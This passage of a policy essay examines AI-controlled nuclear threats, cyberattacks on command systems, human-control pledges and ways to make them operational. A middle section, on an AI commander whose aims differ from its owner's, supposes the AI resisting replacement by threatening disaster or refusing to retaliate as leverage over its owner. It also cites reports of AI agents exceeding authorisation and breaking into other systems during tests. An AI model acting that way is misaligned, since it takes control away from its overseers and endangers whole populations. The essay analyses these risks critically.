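Training can reduce automation bias. Research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it, and Horowitz suggests that slight distrust of a good warning system could be a useful safeguard. Both points support training operators, but training doesn't help once the machine no longer needs an operator's approval.

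Speed also makes disaster more likely to come before the target can comply. A government that wants to concede has to meet, agree and order its forces to stop, and the machine then has to confirm that they have stopped.

### Interference with command systems

An opponent might try to disable a machine instead of conceding to it. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people behave when cyberattacks threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, and each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. A rival of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in one of the state's regions and claimed the territory. In a second, more severe scenario, the rival invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

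The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber exploit that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the rival had the same kind of exploit against them. The teams then wrote plans for responding to the crisis.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
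| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did, the opposite of what theories about frightened, vulnerable states would predict. If the groups were about equal in size, about nine teams used nuclear weapons. The difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance. But if the exploit made no difference, the probability that all nine teams had one would be less than 1 in 500.

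Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability contained the same warnings about uncertainty, but players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the rival's. In the second scenario, more than 80 percent of the teams with an exploit used it, and just over 30 percent of the teams without one still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign to destroy or disable the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3.

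This kind of overconfidence could lead a state to defy an automated threat that is still dangerous. Suppose B faces a machine that has a 9 percent chance of launching if B refuses to concede. B believes it has a 90 percent chance of disabling the machine, so it puts the risk of a launch at 0.9 percent and refuses. If its exploit works only half the time, the actual risk is 4.5 percent, well above the level at which B would have conceded.

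A state that has found a way to switch off an opponent's machine can't warn the opponent, who would then fix the flaw. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* makes the related point that attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) give states rational incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. The machine's owner could rely on it to frighten an adversary that is privately sure it can switch the machine off.

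Vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious about using nuclear weapons themselves, but many also planned to delegate launch authority to lower commanders or automate it. One team planned to tell the rival that its commanders would launch in response to a successful attack on its NC3. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to launch if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These teams saw automation or delegation as a way to deter an opponent. But no team faced a live opponent, so the game couldn't show whether the announcements would have worked. The researchers also made the cyber weapons unrealistically powerful to test the worst case.

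Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while networks that are complex or entangled with other systems make accidental or inadvertent use more likely. A single AI commander that received all the information and sent all the orders would be an obvious target for attack. Its owner could run copies at several sites, but copies that lost contact with each other might disagree about whether the threatened state had complied.

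An attacker could also deceive the machine instead of disabling it. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) report on three RAND Corporation workshops with experts on AI and nuclear weapons, where one group of participants argued that most machine-learning methods are inherently vulnerable to manipulated inputs. The target of a threat could use this weakness to fake its own compliance, and a third party that wanted a war could use it to fake the target's refusal.

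Horowitz and colleagues reply that automation could also protect NC3, for example by defending against cyberattacks, rerouting messages around damaged parts of the network or using drones to replace lost satellites. They admit many of these ideas are speculative. If the ideas work, leaders can be more confident that their orders will get through and will have less reason to delegate the decision in advance.

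### When the machine's aims differ from its owner's

An AI commander might pursue something other than what its owner wants. Nobody has observed this in nuclear bargaining, so the case for worrying about it rests on argument.

Suppose a state trains a system by rewarding it for winning concessions. In a crisis, the opponent offers a compromise worth 6 to the state. Escalating would bring a 99 percent chance of a full concession worth 10 and a 1 percent chance of a disaster worth −1,000. The state would accept the compromise, because escalating is worth −0.1 on average. But if the system's reward is 10 for a full concession, 6 for a compromise and 0 for a disaster, escalating earns it 9.9 on average, so it would escalate.

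The designers could add a penalty for disaster. In this example, any penalty above 390 would make the system settle. But they could easily choose the wrong number. In the King's College tournament, the destruction of a player's cities counted as no worse than losing territory. Even with the right number, designers could test the system only on simulated disasters, and it might behave differently in a real crisis. Horowitz and colleagues warn that AI tools can learn in unexpected ways that don't match their designers' intentions.

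A state that wants to use the machine as a commitment device faces a deeper difficulty, because it needs a machine that will launch even when the state would rather it didn't. A fixed trigger limits this conflict to one situation. If the AI has discretion, the state has to make it indifferent to disaster only after an adversary refuses a demand, without that indifference ever affecting how it judges a compromise, a delay or an ambiguous report.

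An AI with wider goals might also use its control of the weapons against its owner. Suppose the owner decides to replace it, and being switched off would stop it from achieving its goals. If it can create a risk of disaster during the attempt, it can threaten the owner as it would any other target. If the harm to him is 10 from leaving the AI in charge and 1,000 from a disaster, a 1 percent risk of disaster is enough to make him hesitate. His position is weaker if he has kept fewer ways to override the AI.

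The AI's threat would also be hard to believe, because a nuclear war would probably destroy the AI and its chance of achieving its goals. Refusing to work would be a safer form of leverage for the AI. If all of a state's nuclear forces depended on one system, that system could refuse to retaliate against an attack until its owner dropped the plan to replace it. The owner might then be afraid to switch it off during a crisis.

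This argument assumes that the AI has goals beyond the current dispute, understands that its owner might replace it and can plan around him. A fixed trigger does none of this, and an AI trained only to bargain might not either. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do and broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those reports make it harder to assume that a capable agent will stay within its instructions, but breaking into a computer system is very different from blackmailing an owner.

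In 2019, optimists answered that cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning for nuclear operations. This is a good reason to think the danger is not imminent, but it does little to reassure a state that has already decided to delegate. Requiring a second person or system to approve each launch would give that state back the option to hold fire.

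### How the target responds over time

A target that has given in to a machine once will probably try to avoid doing so again. It could build new weapons, attack the machine or build one of its own.

Geist and Lohn argue that AI can cause an arms race through its reputation alone. An AI system for tracking an enemy's missile launchers would be very hard to build, but it would alarm the other side even if it only seemed to work. They see Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone revealed on Russian television in 2015, as a response to a similar insecurity, Russia's fear that American missile defences and precision weapons could prevent it from retaliating. The drone would cross the ocean and evade American defences without human guidance. Outsiders disagree about whether it exists and, if it does, how close it is to deployment.

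The owner of an AI negotiator faces a dilemma. If the machine appears more formidable, its target may concede more in the current crisis but also spend more on weapons before the next one.

Whether the target attacks the machine depends partly on how many demands it expects. Suppose the target loses 10 units with each concession, and an attack on the machine carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster in which it loses 1,000. The expected loss from attacking is then 100 units. If the target expects one demand, it should concede, but if it expects more than ten, it loses less by attacking. The best time to attack may be before the owner switches the machine on. An owner who announces the machine early, so that opponents have time to take it seriously, also gives them time to attack it.

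Optimists can reasonably reply, as Horowitz does, that even with AI, destroying an opponent's nuclear forces would be very difficult, because mobile launchers move before weapons can reach them and submarines are hard to track. But a target might think it only had to disable the machine controlling those forces. The wargame players' faith in their cyber weapons suggests that some governments would overestimate their chances of doing so.

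If the rival state copied the machine, the problem of two-sided commitment would return. If both states then committed only 1 percent of the time, the first owner would lose its advantage but little else. If they raced to commit and each needed an hour to detect the other's commitment, each would lose an average of about 20 per crisis, enough to cancel the gains from two earlier victories.

Some evidence suggests that opponents may react less strongly to AI than these arguments imply. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games played in early 2023 by people with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system, with no observable effect on their strategy. But the games dealt with AI in general, and players might have reacted differently to a machine with authority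 to launch nuclear weapons. A single crisis also leaves no time for an arms race.

Whether the target state builds its own AI negotiator also depends on how secure it feels. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that are confident they can retaliate to see little reason to take risks with automation, while insecure states may accept more risk to protect their arsenals. A state that combined an AI negotiator with better ways of tracking or disabling its opponent's missiles would therefore give the opponent a stronger reason to build one too. The opponent might also rush and not test it properly.

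## Promises to keep humans in control, and their effect on bargaining

States could avoid an arms race in automated launch systems by agreeing not to let a machine decide to launch. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all promised something similar, but their promises differ in scope and none includes a way for other states to verify it.

### What governments have promised

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes most of the official texts in the table. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control agreements.

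| Who and when | Form | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Joint working paper | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Each government's summary of their meeting | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress, 2024 | Law stating US policy | AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions |
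| Russia, May 2026 | Report to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Human judgment plays "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| United States, 2026 | Report to the same conference | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Presidents Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Spoken understanding, according to the US treasury secretary | Any "major military operation" |

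The 2022 wording is the broadest because it covers the actions that inform a decision, which include detecting and assessing an attack. Biden and Xi's agreement covers only the decision itself. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that China's official summary echoed the White House's, so both governments have stated the commitment publicly, but they signed nothing.

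In 2023 the US State Department drafted a declaration on military AI that included the country's 2022 promise to keep humans in control, but the published version leaves the promise out. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, according to Horowitz.

Russia's statement is the vaguest because it doesn't specify which actions require a person. It would probably allow the Perimeter system, because Soviet leaders had to activate the system and officers fired its command rockets.

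On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution demands human control and oversight of these systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines saying that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and it puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

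The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, says that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which would put China, India and Pakistan among the abstentions.

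The three states that made the 2022 promise voted against a resolution on much the same subject. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the US vote to the Trump administration's general dislike of international controls on AI. The US delegation had warned against "creating a global governance regime" when discussing a companion resolution on military AI. The nuclear resolution goes further than the 2022 promise because it covers whole command systems, not just the actions critical to a decision. Even so, the vote suggests that these governments prefer promises they wrote themselves and can change.

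The United States and China have since talked more about AI in general. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. After they met in Washington in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up an incident-reporting channel. According to the Chinese summary, AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification.

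The November understanding is even looser. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first says it covers "any military decisions" and then says it covers major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

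On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for the dialogue and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

None of the promises in the table covers India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Horowitz suggests that states that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may be the most tempted by automation. In early December 2026, 75 states at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

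### What a pledge costs the state that makes it

A state that promises to keep people in control gives up a commitment device. How much it loses depends on the threats it wants to make. If each side has 10 at stake in a dispute and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, as in the brinkmanship example, a risk of about 1 percent is enough to stop an opponent from attacking or to make it give up what it holds. The other percentages in the table are illustrative.

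| Threat | Believed chance of launch if a person decides | Believed chance if a machine decides | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To retaliate after a nuclear attack | 90% | 99% | About 1% |
| To launch unless the opponent leaves a province | 0.5% | 9% | About 1% |

A state that threatens only to retaliate loses nothing by promising to keep humans in control, because its threat works whether a human or a machine is in control. A state that uses a nuclear threat to demand a province would give up that concession by making the promise, since the threat works only if a machine is in control.

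China officially has a policy of no first use, so promising to keep humans in control should weaken its bargaining position very little. The United States is an intermediate case. Its threat to use nuclear weapons to protect its allies is defensive, but harder to believe than a threat to avenge an attack on its own cities. Giving a machine control of the weapons might make that threat more believable.

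The promise may weaken a coercer's bargaining position less than the table suggests. In the British experiments, an ordinary nuclear threat already reduced support for defying Putin, and automating the threat reduced MPs' support by only about nine more percentage points. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to AI anyway, which fits Horowitz's view that leaders want to control escalation. If both are right, the promise rules out something most governments did not want to do.

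Other states also learn little about a government from a promise that is easy to make. Suppose half of all states want only to defend themselves and the other half want to coerce others. All the defensive states promise human control. If a fifth of the coercive states promise it too, a state that promises has an 83 percent chance of being defensive. If all the coercive states promise it, the chance is 50 percent, the same as before any state promised. Coercive states have less reason to refuse when the promise is vaguely worded.

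### Breaking the promise

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons. A weapon's design offers some indirect evidence. In 2016 the American general in charge of the bomber force said he planned to keep a crew on the new B-21 bomber, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia has been developing the Status-6 nuclear underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed nuclear bombers without crews. But the presence or absence of a crew doesn't show whether a person or a machine gave the order to attack.

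Verifying a promise to keep humans in control matters less for blackmail than for other uses of automation. A state can secretly break its promise to protect itself, much as the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, but it can't use a machine to win concessions unless the target knows about it. The promise's effect on bargaining therefore depends on what happens to a state that breaks it openly.

Suppose a challenger is 99.5 percent sure that the target will concede once the machine is on. If the challenger gains 10 when the target concedes and loses 1,000 when it doesn't, switching the machine on is worth about 5 on average. A penalty of more than 5, such as sanctions or the loss of an ally, would make it a bad gamble. If the challenger is certain that the target will concede, the penalty has to be more than 10. A modest penalty could therefore restrain a cautious leader, but it would do less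 to restrain an overconfident one, who is more likely to cause a disaster.

The promises set no penalties of this kind. They also allow a state to build a launch system that requires a person's approval, and removing that requirement in a crisis might take only a software change. A leader who thought he was about to lose a war might not care much about his country's diplomatic reputation.

A penalty could also make a broken promise more frightening. A state that accepts sanctions to switch on a machine shows that it cares a great deal about the dispute. This is how sunk costs work as signals in Fearon's theory. But if switching the machine off would end the sanctions, its owner would have a reason to give up, which would give the target a reason to wait.

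### What a human in the loop leaves to the machine

Suppose a warning system reports an attack, and three minutes later an AI gives the president three possible responses. He has nine minutes before the missiles land, and he picks the first response. This would satisfy the 2024 promise, because a person made the decision. It might also satisfy the 2022 promise if an officer had glanced at the warning before passing it on. Because of automation bias, the officer and the president would both be likely to accept the systems' output.

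In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams objects to relying on the "human in the loop" because it isn't clear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

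The promises also allow a machine to do most of the bargaining. An AI could choose the demand, set the deadline, decide which forces to move and estimate how much risk the target would accept, while the president kept the power to launch. Every alert it ordered could make an accident or a misreading more likely. Brinkmanship doesn't require a deliberate decision to start a nuclear war, so promises about the launch decision hardly limit it, though they do rule out an automatic trigger with no person involved.

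A state could get around that limit while literally keeping a human in the loop. It could put an officer between the machine and the missiles, order him to approve whatever the machine recommended, and tell the target about the arrangement. Suppose the target thinks that, if it refused, there would be a 90 percent chance of the machine recommending a launch and a one in three chance of the officer obeying. Refusing would then carry a 30 percent risk of a launch, far above the 1 percent needed to make the target concede.

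The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that none of the main international efforts adequately addresses the new paths to escalation that AI decision-support systems create. It predates the US–China talks of 2026, but the understandings from those talks don't mention decision support.

### Proposals for making human control operational

Kimball called in July 2026 for nuclear-armed states to go beyond a general promise and take specific steps:

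- Commit themselves, in a binding agreement or through coordinated action, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Build automatic "firebreaks" into command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use until a person approved it. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority.
- Keep AI out of the choice of targets, both in advance plans and after a nuclear war has begun.
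- Report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) added independent audits. Physical separation would probably be the most useful step against blackmail, because installing a connection in a crisis should take longer than changing a setting. But a rival would have to inspect some of a state's most secret equipment to be sure the systems were separate.

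Kimball also wants nuclear states to agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Keeping to this would rule out all coercive nuclear threats, whether a person or a machine was in charge. States that rely on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion would have a strong reason to refuse.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes narrower proposals by two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposed red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

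Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. This would remove one source of accidents, but it wouldn't have stopped the players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame, who chose to launch such attacks themselves. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

The US–China incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and helps them communicate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Sisson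 said that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command.

Such a channel is most useful when both sides want to avoid a war. A state practising brinkmanship might answer slowly to keep its opponent worried, or describe a deliberate move as an accident. But if both governments had reported ordinary incidents honestly for several years, each would have more reason to believe the other's explanation in a crisis.

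Fail-safe reviews don't require cooperation from a rival. A government periodically commissions a comprehensive, independent review of its own nuclear systems to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to extend these reviews to AI. Reviewers would need to find out where AI is already in use, including in intelligence and cyber operations outside the launch system, and what weaknesses it creates. They would also need to recheck three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that testing can show whether a technology works.

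Reviews cannot find every problem. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, cautioned in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. A state that published the results of its review to reassure a rival might also reveal weaknesses that the rival could attack.

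### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The main argument against a firm limit on automation is that it could tempt an enemy to kill a country's leaders. If nobody with launch authority survives, or if the order can't get through, the country might not retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand grew out of a similar fear. Horowitz accepts that militaries that fear such an attack might, in theory, be more likely to consider fully automating their early-warning systems, but he thinks this is less likely in practice.

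A state can meet most of this need by passing launch authority to other people and having forces that can survive the attack. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of killing or cutting off everyone who can normally order a launch. Three commanders elsewhere are ready to take over, and each has a 30 percent chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling to launch. If these chances are independent, the probability of retaliation rises from 80 to about 99.5 percent. An automatic system could add at most about half a percentage point.

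The chances may not be independent, because an attack that cut off the leaders might also cut off the commanders. If it did so in a quarter of the cases where the leaders were lost, the probability of retaliation would be about 95 percent. Even 80 percent would be more than enough to deter an attacker with 10 to gain and 1,000 to lose.

The argument for automation is stronger when an enemy expects to be attacked anyway, because it then has little to lose by striking first, and a 20 percent chance of escaping retaliation might tempt it. But delegating launch authority to other people would also reduce that chance. The promises made so far allow this, since they don't require the president or party leader to give the order personally, and American presidents have delegated launch authority before.

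Delegating launch authority to commanders has its own risks, since more people could launch by mistake or without permission. But a commander can question a false alarm, while an automatic system might respond to it before anyone questioned it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that automated retaliatory launch is "highly risky and should be avoided".

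Horowitz expects insecure states to be the most tempted to automate. If he is right, a state that wants a rival to keep its promise to keep humans in control has a reason not to threaten the rival's submarines, mobile missiles or command posts.
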